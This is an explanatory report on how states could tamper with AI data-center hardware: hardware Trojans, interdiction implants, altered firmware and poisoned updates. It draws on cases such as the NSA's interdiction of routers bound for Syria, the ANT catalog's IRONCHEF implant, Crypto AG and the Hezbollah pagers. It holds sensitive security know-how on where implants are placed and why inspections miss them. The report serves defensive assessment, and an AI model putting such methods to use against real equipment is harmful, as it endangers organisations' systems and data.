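# Testing AI Lab Resistance to Supply-Chain Interdiction and Hardware Implants

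## How an AI cluster reaches the data center, and where it can be tampered with

A supply-chain attack alters a product before it reaches the buyer, or alters the updates that the buyer installs later. Interdiction is a supply-chain attack in which the attacker intercepts equipment between seller and buyer, changes it and sends it on. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier, 2019) gives the example of Cisco routers that the US National Security Agency intercepted and altered on their way to the Syrian telephone company. It also gives examples of other supply-chain attacks, including chips altered at the factory and software updates that carry malware. During interdiction, the attacker may add a hardware implant, a component added to a finished device to gain access to it.

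AI developers are attractive targets. They train their largest models on clusters, which are thousands of servers wired together to work on one computation. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 NVIDIA chips to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and was planning machines with 400,000 newer ones. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. A developer's exposure, and whether anyone could test it, depends on who handles the equipment on its way to the data center and what each of them could do to it.

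### Inside one server

An AI server is several computers in one case. The accelerators, chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, do the computation for training and running models. An ordinary processor runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. Network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster, and in training clusters they commonly write directly to accelerator memory without involving the operating system. Optical transceivers, finger-sized modules that plug into the network ports, convert electrical signals into light for the fiber and contain their own small controllers.

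The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that administrators use to reconfigure the server, monitor its health and install new firmware remotely, even when the server is switched off. NVIDIA's security researchers examined BMC firmware from data centers, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, they warn that an attacker who controls one unprotected BMC can gain lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet of servers.

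Nearly all these parts run firmware, low-level software stored in the device that runs before and beneath the operating system. To control which firmware a device accepts, the vendor usually signs each file with a secret key that only the vendor should have, and the device checks the signature before running the file. A component called the root of trust makes the first check at start-up, and nothing earlier in the process can check it. The root of trust also helps the device produce an attestation, a signed report stating which firmware and settings it is running. These protections depend on the vendor having kept the key secret and the factory having built the root of trust as designed.

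### From design files to a running machine

An accelerator starts as an abstract model of a circuit, which engineers write and design software translates into a physical layout. The engineers also license ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. According to IAPS, a leading AI chip takes a year or longer to design at companies with tens of thousands of employees. A state could recruit one of those engineers or alter a licensed block before the designer receives it. Designers check their work with simulation, automated code scans and formal proofs about parts of the logic. But these checks are meant to find mistakes, and a circuit that stays idle until a rare signal activates it can pass them.

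The designer sends the finished layout to a chip factory. The layout is turned into photomasks, patterned plates that work like stencils. Light shining through them prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer after layer, over hundreds of steps. Someone who edits a mask changes every chip printed from it without altering the designer's files. A different facility usually cuts the wafer into single chips, tests them and seals the good ones into packages. NVIDIA's H100 shares a package with six memory chips, so even a single "chip" has parts from more than one maker. A state could add or swap a piece of silicon inside the package at this stage. The plant tests chips at extreme temperatures and voltages, which exposes weak parts but does little to detect hidden ones.

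Next, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, along with power regulators, connectors and the memory that stores firmware. Workers then fit the boards, BMC, network cards and storage into a case, load firmware and test the finished server. Much of the work in both steps is done by contract manufacturers, companies that build servers sold or used under another company's name. These companies, and anyone who controls them, can change a component or load different firmware, so the risk depends a good deal on where their factories are.

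After the crates leave the factory, they pass through carriers, warehouses and customs offices, none of which built the machine or would recognize a wrong part. At the data center, the operator and its contractors take over, installing much more than servers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, warns that cables, cooling and power systems could be tampered with before installation. It lists such attacks as neglected, partly because responsibility for defending against them is split among several vendors and providers.

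Custody does not really end there, since vendors keep sending firmware, drivers and software libraries for as long as the cluster runs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which an attacker, without physical access to any server, uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package index. The package had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework that AI developers use to build models, and the standard installation tool gave priority to the public copy. People who thought they were installing a test version of PyTorch got code that collected usernames, network addresses and files from their home directories.

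| Stage | Who has custody | What a state could change | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chip designer; suppliers of licensed blocks | Design files, licensed circuit blocks | Chip Trojan |
| Fabrication | Chip factory; mask maker | Photomasks | Chip Trojan |
| Packaging and test | Packaging plant | Silicon inside the package | Implant |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer | Components on the board | Board implant |
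| Server integration | Contract manufacturer or server vendor | Components, factory-loaded firmware | Board implant, altered firmware |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouses, customs | Anything inside the crate | Board implant, altered firmware |
| Installation | Data-center operator and contractors | Cables, transceivers, power and cooling units | Board implant, altered firmware |
| Operation | Operator; vendors, through updates | Firmware, drivers, libraries | Poisoned vendor update |

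### Four attacks, by people and by reach

The attacks in the table differ most in how many people must cooperate and how many machines they affect. The numbers of people are guesses based on who has to handle the product.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or fabrication. In principle, one engineer with access to the design files could insert it, and Schneier estimates that thousands of people could each slip a back door into a finished product alone. In practice, the change has to get past colleagues who test the design, and someone who alters the masks must also understand another person's layout well enough to add a working circuit without breaking anything. The attack would probably take a handful of specialists. NVIDIA shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. A change to the design files would have reached all of them, and an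 edited set of masks would have reached whatever share was printed from it. The attacker cannot choose who receives the altered chips, so the Trojan needs a trigger that fires only in the target data center.

Interdiction requires a small team to open the crate, add the part and close it again, and someone at a carrier or customs office who helps or ignores the tampering. The manufacturer doesn't need to know. The team can compromise only the machines it handles, whereas adding the same implant at the factory would reach a whole production run. But someone would then have to change the board files or the assembly program, and the people who inspect finished boards would have to miss the implant or keep quiet about it.

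Money is a minor obstacle to tampering with hardware. In *Supply Chain Security Talk* (2019), Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who has tried to authenticate his own products' supply chains, describes attacks that range from a penny and a few seconds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and months of work. Slides in Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) give his estimates for implants hidden inside a chip's package. Wiring an extra piece of silicon into an existing package costs in the low tens of thousands of dollars, while an implant in a package barely larger than the silicon itself costs in the middle hundreds of thousands. The trade in counterfeit chips has pushed these prices down, because forgers need the same techniques. Margin Research considers ordinary counterfeits and recycled parts the most likely problem in a supply chain. This complicates the search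 for implants, because a wrong part is probably the result of fraud rather than spying.

An attacker can alter firmware without adding or replacing any components. One person with brief access to the device, or to the firmware file that the factory loads, may be able to do it. If the device checks signatures properly, that person also needs the vendor's signing key or a flaw in the check. The change may affect a single server or every unit the factory loads with the same file. River Loop Security (2018), a consultancy, wrote that it had seen numerous compromises through firmware modified during manufacturing or in a later update, while public attention was on added chips.

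In a poisoned vendor update, the attacker breaks into the vendor's systems or steals its signing key, and the vendor's distribution channel carries the malicious file to customers, who install it themselves. No insider has to cooperate, and every customer who updates is exposed. The NotPetya worm of 2017 spread through a fraudulent update to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused an estimated $10 billion or more in damage. An operator that installs one driver release across its fleet would put a poisoned release on every machine. Sending the file to every customer also gives many outsiders a chance to notice it, which a state targeting one developer may not want.

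In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND, twenty specialists rated how feasible various attacks are for attackers of different strength. They judged software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. They rated hardware compromise as much harder for weak attackers, since it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence on the ground, all of which intelligence services have.

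### Security levels and the attacker behind SL5

The usual scale for how strong an attacker a developer can withstand comes from a RAND (2024) report on the theft of model weights, based largely on interviews with about thirty experts. It defines five security levels by the kind of operation a system at each level can likely thwart. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, roughly one person with some expertise, a few days and $1,000. SL2 covers a skilled individual with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 covers insiders, as well as criminal groups of about ten professionals with several months and $1 million. SL4 covers a state-backed team of about 100 people with a year and $10 million.

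SL5, the highest level, is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Such an operation is comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They also have infrastructure built up over decades and state resources such as legal cover. Even Huang's most expensive implant would fit within the SL3 attacker's $1 million budget, but the criminal group lacks a way into the factory or the customs warehouse. States spend even less per operation than the implant's price suggests because, as RAND points out, they develop a capability once and use it many times.

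A system meets SL5 if it could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations, which is a modest definition for such a high level. In 2024 RAND judged even this impossible at the time, and thought it would probably take help from the national security community. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). The task force is an industry group that wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its draft requirements, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assume the same attacker.

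These levels are a useful common language, but they are not measurements. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones, and their views on supply-chain attacks varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. There is little data to settle the disagreement. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

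### Stealing the weights, spoiling the training

RAND's security levels cover only theft. The 2024 report deliberately excludes attacks on a model's integrity, meaning changes to the model or its training, and on its availability. The SL5 draft covers all three. A state might want to steal a model or sabotage it, and these goals require different attacks.

Frontier model weights run to terabytes, and IAPS lists the ways a thief could get them out of the building: the main network, the separate management network that BMCs connect to, or a covert channel. An implant might instead steal something small, such as the key that decrypts the weights, while another part of the operation copies the weights themselves. Either way, some data must leave the building, and a defender can watch for it or limit how much gets out.

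Sabotage doesn't require sending data out of the data center. A tampered accelerator could, for example, occasionally return a slightly wrong number. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories list slowing an AI system down and degrading its accuracy among the aims that traditional security assessments tend to overlook. Chips in large clusters also fail in normal use, so a few extra faults might be mistaken for ordinary failures.

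Thiergart argues that sabotage becomes more important as theft becomes somewhat less useful. A state whose own models are nearly as good gains less by stealing a rival's. But if AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors, the leader might permanently lose its position after a delay of a few weeks at the wrong moment. She adds that covert sabotage could start gradually, as underperformance and wasted computing. Her argument is based on incentives, and she gives no case in which this has happened. Still, it means that a developer could pass every test for stolen weights without knowing whether anyone had interfered with its training.

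### A working defense and an untampered machine

The SL5 draft separates testing whether a defense works from checking whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. For the first task, testers sample accelerators before acceptance and check whether the chips keep the host computer out of their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. For the second, they inspect hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Equipment can pass the first set of tests even if someone has tampered with it. A chip with a Trojan can still reject unsigned firmware, and firmware signed with a stolen key passes a signature check that is working as designed. Thiergart and colleagues note that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install back doors that "bypass all other security mechanisms."

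With software, a computer can close part of the gap between check and use. It can load a program into memory, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes), check the vendor's signature on that hash, and run the exact copy it checked. Huang points out that hardware has no equivalent, because "hashing" a server would mean taking it apart and inspecting every transistor and wire, which is impractical and would probably destroy it. He describes the supply chain as one long gap between time of check and time of use. A company can review the design files and guard the assembly line, but those checks can't detect tampering that happens later, while a courier has the product.

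A small random sample is likely to miss tampering that affects only a few servers. Suppose a state has intercepted 10 of 10,000 servers and put implants in them, and a tester opens 100 at random with a method that never misses an implant. The chance of finding at least one of the 10 is about one in ten. For 95 percent confidence, the tester would have to open roughly 2,600. A Trojan added at the mask stage is in every chip made from that mask, so the tester would need to examine only one. But the tester would have to compare that chip with a golden sample, a unit known to be untampered, and every chip from the same factory may carry the same change.

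## What leaked documents and admitted operations show states have done

The strongest evidence that states tamper with equipment before delivery comes from their own internal documents and one prime minister's admission. The documents are mostly American and cover routers, servers, disks and cipher machines. None mentions an AI cluster. The closest parallel involving AI hardware is a news report that US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers.

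### Network equipment bound for Syria

Interdiction is the best-documented method because an NSA manager described it in an internal newsletter. According to *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), by the agency's chief of Access and Target Development, agents intercept servers, routers and other network devices on their way to a target and redirect them to a secret location. There, employees of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking unit, install "beacon implants", which contact their operators once the devices are running. The staff then repackage the devices and send them on to the buyer. The article's two photographs show staff opening a package and the "load station" where they install the beacon.

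The manager gives the example of a delivery to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which wanted the devices for its part of the internet backbone. After several months, a beacon in one of them called back to the NSA's covert infrastructure. TAO used this access to explore the network and found that the company's mobile phone traffic ran over the same backbone. The NSA, which had never broken into that mobile network before, could now automatically collect call records showing who had phoned whom and where they were. The access also led to other mobile networks in the region.

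The implant only provided access, and remote operators did the rest later. The manager doesn't explain why the beacon took months to make contact, but a buyer who had watched the new devices' traffic for a week or two after delivery would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The manager calls these "some of the most productive operations in TAO" because they place access points in networks that are hard to enter remotely. The manager mentions no failures and doesn't say how many shipments were intercepted, but had no obvious reason to invent an operation for readers inside the same agency.

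The German news magazine Der Spiegel had reported the practice in December 2013, citing internal NSA documents, and The Washington Times (2013) carried an Associated Press version of the story. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the photographs the following May, from the files of the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Desk's *Cisco slams NSA for intercepting packages en route to customers* describes four agents removing tape from a Cisco-branded box, with several more Cisco boxes in the room. The newsletter's text names no manufacturer, so the common claim that the Syrian devices were Cisco routers is inferred from the text and the photograph together. The inference is reasonable, but the photograph may show a different shipment.

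Cisco objected publicly, with executive Mark Chandler writing that the company ought to be able to count on the government not to "interfere with the lawful delivery of our products". The Desk noted that Chandler did not say Cisco knew nothing about the interdiction. It may well have known nothing, since interdiction does not require the manufacturer's help.

### The ANT catalog

In the same month as its report on interdiction, Der Spiegel published 49 pages, dating from 2008 and 2009, of the NSA ANT division's catalog of tools for TAO. *Shopping for Spy Gear* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2014) presented the catalog as confirming years of speculation. Each page describes one tool under a code name, usually with a price, ranging from $0 to $250,000.

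The tools cover much of the equipment then found in an ordinary data center. They include implants for Dell and Hewlett-Packard servers, for Cisco, Juniper and Huawei firewalls, and for Juniper and Huawei routers. One tool alters the firmware of hard disks from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. The catalog also has USB plugs and network sockets that look normal but contain a radio. Some of the implants sit in firmware, where they can keep working after someone erases the disk and installs a new operating system, according to a Der Spiegel passage quoted in Boing Boing (2013).

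Schneier (2014) reproduces the entry for IRONCHEF, which targets a Hewlett-Packard ProLiant server, a common business model at the time. "Through interdiction", TAO adds a hardware implant with a two-way radio and a software implant that does the spying. IRONCHEF is in the server's start-up firmware and communicates with the hardware implant. If the owner finds and deletes the spying software, IRONCHEF lets NSA staff at a listening post get back into the machine, find out why the software disappeared, and reinstall it. The entry gives the status as "Ready for Immediate Delivery".

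An AI developer that found malware on such a server would normally wipe the machine and reinstall everything, but that would not end the intrusion. Monitoring the network would not be enough either, because the radio link doesn't use the owner's network. The entry gives no range or data rate for the radio, so it is unclear whether the link could carry anything larger than a decryption key. IRONCHEF was built for one server model, so the NSA had to know in advance what the target was buying. That is easier with an AI cluster, where thousands of servers may be identical.

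The entry shows that the tool was ready to use but doesn't record any use of it. The server model is long out of date, and the method probably is too. Server makers have since added stronger checks on start-up firmware, and no public document shows what the NSA developed in response.

According to SecurityWeek, Der Spiegel did not allege that the makers of the servers and network equipment had helped the NSA develop the implants, and each company told the media it did not know about the NSA's activities. Dell's chief security officer, John McClurg, wrote that the company does not work with any government to compromise its products, and Cisco began looking into the allegations.

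It is still unclear who leaked the catalog. Many people assume it was Snowden, because it appeared in the middle of his disclosures and one of the journalists who published it, Jacob Appelbaum, also worked on them. But Appelbaum has never identified the source, and NSA officials did not believe the program Snowden used to copy files had reached the catalog. James Bamford, a journalist who covers the intelligence agencies, had full access to Snowden's files and found no reference to the catalog in an automated search. He concluded that someone else leaked it, and Schneier thinks so too.

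This makes the catalog somewhat weaker evidence than the newsletter, whose route to the public is known. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers later released a set of hacking tools, and the security researcher Matt Suiche argued that they could be genuine because some of their names matched the catalog's. The match is also slight, indirect evidence that the catalog is genuine, although someone forging the tools could have copied the names from Der Spiegel. The NSA declined to comment. Security specialists generally treat the catalog as authentic, and nothing that has come out since gives a reason to doubt it.

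### Crypto AG, a vendor that two spy agencies owned

A spy agency that owns a manufacturer doesn't need to intercept its shipments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a 2020 Washington Post investigation, relies on a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German one. US and German officials did not dispute the documents' authenticity.

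The CIA and the BND paid about $5.75 million for Crypto AG, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names. The NSA designed the inner workings of a model that the company introduced in 1967. These machines appeared to produce an endless stream of random characters, but the sequence repeated often enough for NSA analysts to find the pattern. Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. It sold to more than 120 countries. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign diplomatic cables and other government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA carried on until it sold off the company's assets in 2018.

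The Swiss parliament's investigation is the best official confirmation. Its intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, interviewed 32 current and former officials and obtained the CIA history. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee wrote that it had no doubt the history was authentic, although it found errors in the passages about Switzerland. It also established that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that Crypto AG belonged to foreign agencies and exported weak devices.

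The Swiss federal police knew none of this when they investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, after Iran had arrested one of its salesmen. They had to stop without establishing who owned the company, although another office of the Swiss government knew. An AI developer reviewing its suppliers has much less to work with than the police, who had legal powers and were working in the company's home country.

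Some buyers avoided the rigged machines. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never became customers. The GPDel also assumes that the Swiss authorities never received weak devices. It thought it important that they could examine the equipment they bought, or even influence its design, which it believes is possible only with suppliers that develop and build in Switzerland. Few AI developers could examine the accelerators they buy or influence how they are designed.

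An ordinary inspection would not have helped the other customers, because their machines were as the company intended and had not been tampered with after production. In principle, two governments could have compared their machines and noticed that they differed, but a foreign ministry has little reason to show its cipher equipment to another country.

### The pagers that passed inspection

In September 2024, pagers and then walkie-talkies belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militant group, exploded on two consecutive days. The blasts killed nearly 40 people and wounded nearly 3,000, according to Arab News' *Israel PM says okayed Lebanon pager attacks* (2024). Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement until November, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet that he had approved the operation. His office then confirmed the remark, according to DW's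 *Netanyahu says he approved Lebanon pager attacks* (2024).

Israel ran the sale of the pagers itself instead of intercepting another seller's shipment. Former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told CBS News that they had set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, to deceive the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo into working with them. They also placed fake advertisements and customer reviews online to make a heavier pager look desirable. When outsiders tried to order it, Mossad quoted a high price to deter them. The explosive pagers therefore went only to the intended target, which is hard to achieve by tampering at a factory that supplies the open market.

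Starting in 2022, Hezbollah examined its pagers after they were delivered, according to two sources cited in *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks*, a Reuters story in Dawn. Members carried some through airports to see whether they would set off alarms. The checks found nothing, and the group was still handing out pagers on the day of the attack. A later Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post reported that Mossad had built the devices so that an X-ray would not reveal the tampering.

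These details come from unnamed sources, who did not specify which scanners Hezbollah had used. The case is still rare because a suspicious buyer with a strong motive looked for tampering and missed it. Hezbollah apparently assumed that any explosives would trigger an alarm, and Mossad had planned for that check. The devices also worked as pagers for up to two years before they exploded. A tester who examines a server when it arrives has the same problem because the attacker can study the usual inspections in advance and wait until they are over.

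### Location trackers in AI servers

In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips, the kind of equipment AI developers buy, to catch smugglers diverting them to China in breach of US export controls (reprinted in Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro.

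The trackers were usually in the packaging. But two people in the supply chain said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging, and some inside the servers. Reuters could not determine how often this happens. The sources didn't know who had installed the trackers or where along the route.

A tracker reports where a server is and, as far as anyone has said, gives no access to what runs on it, so it is not a hardware implant in the usual sense. But someone evidently opened AI servers between the factory and the customer, put electronics in them and closed them again, the same steps the NSA manager described in 2010. The practice dates back to at least 1985, when US Customs intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and installed a tracker under a search warrant, according to a court decision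 found by Reuters. Agents sometimes work with administrative approval instead of a warrant, and they may or may not tell the manufacturer.

Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia told Reuters that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, according to the version of the story published in The Nation, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Both statements are consistent with the Reuters report, which claims that someone else adds the trackers later.

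Smugglers found some of the trackers, though nobody knows how many they missed. Two resellers in China said they routinely inspected diverted servers for trackers, and a third person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them. In an affidavit from a criminal case, one conspirator tells another to check servers carefully for a tracker. So people who open every machine and know what to look for can find added electronics, at least when the part is as big as a smartphone, as some of these trackers were.

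Governments also hold AI servers openly, for ordinary legal reasons. Malaysian customs officers recently stopped servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Nobody has suggested that the officers altered the servers.

Chips on the black market are even more exposed to tampering, because buyers have no reliable way to learn who handled them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An American developer that orders directly from the manufacturer faces less of this risk.

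### What reaches the public, and how late

| Operation | When it took place | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interdiction | By 2010 | December 2013; photographs in May 2014 | Leaked NSA documents |
| ANT catalog tools | Ready by 2008–2009 | December 2013 | Unidentified leaker |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | February 2020 | Leaked CIA and BND histories, then a Swiss inquiry |
| Hezbollah pagers | 2022–2024 | September 2024 | The devices exploded; Israel admitted it in November |
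| Trackers in AI servers | At least 2024 | August 2025 | Unnamed sources; resellers had found some trackers |

Together, these cases show that the United States, West Germany and Israel tampered with products before delivery, but not how often. To estimate how likely it is that a given AI server has an implant, a tester would need to know how many shipments agencies intercept and how they choose them. No one has published that information, including the NSA manager, whose phrase "most productive" does not indicate how many operations there were.

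The record also contains little about China or Russia, the states an American AI developer would probably worry about most. This is mainly because Snowden had access to American files, and no comparable collection of Chinese or Russian documents on hardware tampering has come out. The best-known allegation against China, Bloomberg's reports of tiny chips on server boards, remains in dispute. The record is therefore poor evidence that the United States tampers with hardware more than its rivals do, or that its rivals use the same methods.

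Agencies have reason to keep such operations secret even after they end, because exposure warns other targets and embarrasses companies that may have helped. In Switzerland, successive defense ministers never learned of their own intelligence service's dealings with Crypto AG. The GPDel also found that the service had destroyed records of its exchanges with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014, although the rules required it to keep them. Published material is often incomplete. The Washington Post's source allowed it to publish only excerpts from the Crypto AG histories, and Der Spiegel thought its copy of the catalog was probably far from complete.

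The public learned of the Israeli operation because the attack could not stay hidden, but a state can copy model weights or slow a training run without any such public event. Of these operations, only the trackers became public because a buyer inspected the equipment. A buyer who finds an implant might also keep quiet, to avoid alarming customers or to watch what the attacker does next.

Some implants probably go unnoticed because few people look for them. *How Many Million BIOSes Would You Like To Infect*, a 2015 white paper on attacks against start-up firmware, noted that leaks had shown the NSA had been able to infect such firmware since at least 2008. Yet no security software had detected such an infection in the wild. Either very few machines were infected or hardly anyone was checking. The leaked documents do not show which, and finding out would require examining a large number of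 machines.

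## Disputed reports of implanted hardware, and what would prove one

Between 2018 and 2021, Bloomberg published three reports accusing China of tampering with servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. They are the closest public counterpart to the leaked NSA documents, but they rest mostly on unnamed sources. Bloomberg has never retracted them, but the companies and agencies involved have denied them, and nobody has shown an altered board in public.

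### Bloomberg's three reports

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in "The Big Hack" that a unit of the Chinese military had used subcontractors' factories to add a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards. Testers supposedly found it in 2015 in servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg wrote that Apple had found such chips the same year and that the operation had affected almost 30 companies. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* explains that the alleged implant was attached to the baseboard management controller (BMC). Because a BMC can install the operating system, it can interfere with how the server starts.

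Bloomberg told Fleishman (2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*) that it had spent more than a year on the story and conducted over 100 interviews. It said 17 people, including officials and company insiders, had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks", which doesn't mean that 17 people had seen a chip. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg quoted by name, later annotated the article source by source in Securing Hardware's *The Big Hack* (2019). The anonymous sources included three Apple insiders, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and six current or former national security officials. One person had seen a contractor's report for Amazon, and another had seen photographs and X-ray images, but Bloomberg published none of this material.

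The second report, five days later, had a named witness. Yossi Appleboum, co-chief executive of the security company Sepio Systems, said he had found an implant in the Ethernet connector of a Supermicro server at a large US telecom company. Experts had inspected the server after noticing unusual communications from it. A nondisclosure agreement prevented Appleboum from naming the telecom company. Axios' *Bloomberg* (2018) noted that this gave the first story some general support but was not evidence that the chip in that story existed.

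Appleboum objected to how Bloomberg had used his work. In ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro*, he said he had found similar tampering in equipment from several big American brands and thought Supermicro was innocent. His "educated guess" was that most tampering happens after manufacturing, because a factory has a name and address that investigators can go back to. In one case outside the United States, he said, someone had paid a man to switch boxes during shipment. That case would be interdiction, whereas Bloomberg's first report described an attack at the factory. Appleboum has published no board either, and his company sells protection against such implants.

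In February 2021 the reporters behind the first story published "The Long Hack", which described a decade of incidents. In one, the Defense Department supposedly found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China. DCD, a data-center trade publication, attributes this to "secret chips". But the headline in Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) refers to "bad BIOS", meaning altered start-up firmware, and Bloomberg itself described code hidden in the chips that start the machine. In a 2014 incident at Intel, malware came from an update site. Only the FBI's warnings to companies about an extra chip concerned a hardware implant.

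Bloomberg's 2021 sourcing was broader than in 2018 but further from the hardware. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes Bloomberg's attribution to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Several people described briefings by the FBI, and a security executive told Bloomberg that the Air Force had briefed him on a chip "architected onto the final device". Someone who attended a briefing can confirm what the government believed, or wanted companies to believe, but not what was on the board. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) reports that the security researcher Matt Tait complained of "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". Hackett adds that Bloomberg no longer pressed its claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned the two companies only to say that they had asked for a retraction.

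Bloomberg offered a reason for the lack of public evidence. According to DCD, US officials reportedly kept Supermicro servers off classified networks but left many others running, because they wanted to learn what the hackers were after before revealing that they knew. Intelligence agencies do behave this way, but there would also be no public evidence if the officials had found nothing.

### Denials and inspections

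Apple (2018) denied the story in unusual detail. It said it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. It also said its Topsy unit had about 2,000 Supermicro servers, not the 7,000 Bloomberg reported. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded the infection was accidental.

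Apple chief executive Tim Cook said the company had searched its emails and its data center, financial and shipment records, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story*. But a senior Apple engineer told BuzzFeed News, in a passage Gizmodo quoted, that nobody had given the investigators a chip, a board or an email to examine, which left them with only a description of what they were looking for.

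Amazon's denial contradicts Bloomberg on a checkable point. Amazon's security chief wrote in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that the company had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, that the report identified no modified chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. Either there was another report, or the person who described one to Bloomberg was mistaken. Amazon could have helped settle this by publishing the report, but hasn't.

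Supermicro (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip, and that no customer or government agency had told it of one. In December 2018 it announced the results of an inquiry by an outside firm, which Reuters identified as Nardello & Co. According to SecurityWeek's *Super Micro*, the testers examined a "representative sample" that included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in it, and newer boards. They found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". Fleishman (2018), in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*, noted that Supermicro did not release the report, though it offered customers some details on request. The public therefore doesn't know how many boards Nardello examined, who chose them or what methods the testers used.

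River Loop Security (2018) published a second inspection with more technical detail. Its engineers took Supermicro boards apart without a schematic, so they used scans and electrical probes to work out what each part was connected to. They X-rayed some boards, partly because Bloomberg had described chips buried between the layers, and compared the boards' firmware with archived copies. They found no suspicious chips, but they did not cut open the ordinary-looking ones, so they could have missed a malicious circuit inside a normal package. The firm warned that even a perfect check of one board gives no certainty about the other ten thousand from the same line.

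Government agencies also backed the companies. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. DHS later told the Senate in writing that it "does not have any evidence to support the claims". Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018) that he had seen no evidence, but added that "we're always watching". Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, worried that the search for evidence amounted to "chasing shadows". In 2021 the NSA told Bloomberg that it could not confirm the new claims, according to a statement by Supermicro (2021).

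### Objections from the experts Bloomberg quoted

FitzPatrick had explained to the reporters how implants work in theory. In a podcast interview quoted in 9to5Mac's *One of Bloomberg’s sources told them Chinese spy chip story* (2018), he said the technical details in Bloomberg's article seemed to come from those conversations, and he was surprised that the anonymous sources had confirmed everything he described. When one of the reporters asked him what a signal coupler looked like, he sent a link to a part in a catalog, and the same part appeared in the article's pictures of the supposed spy chip.

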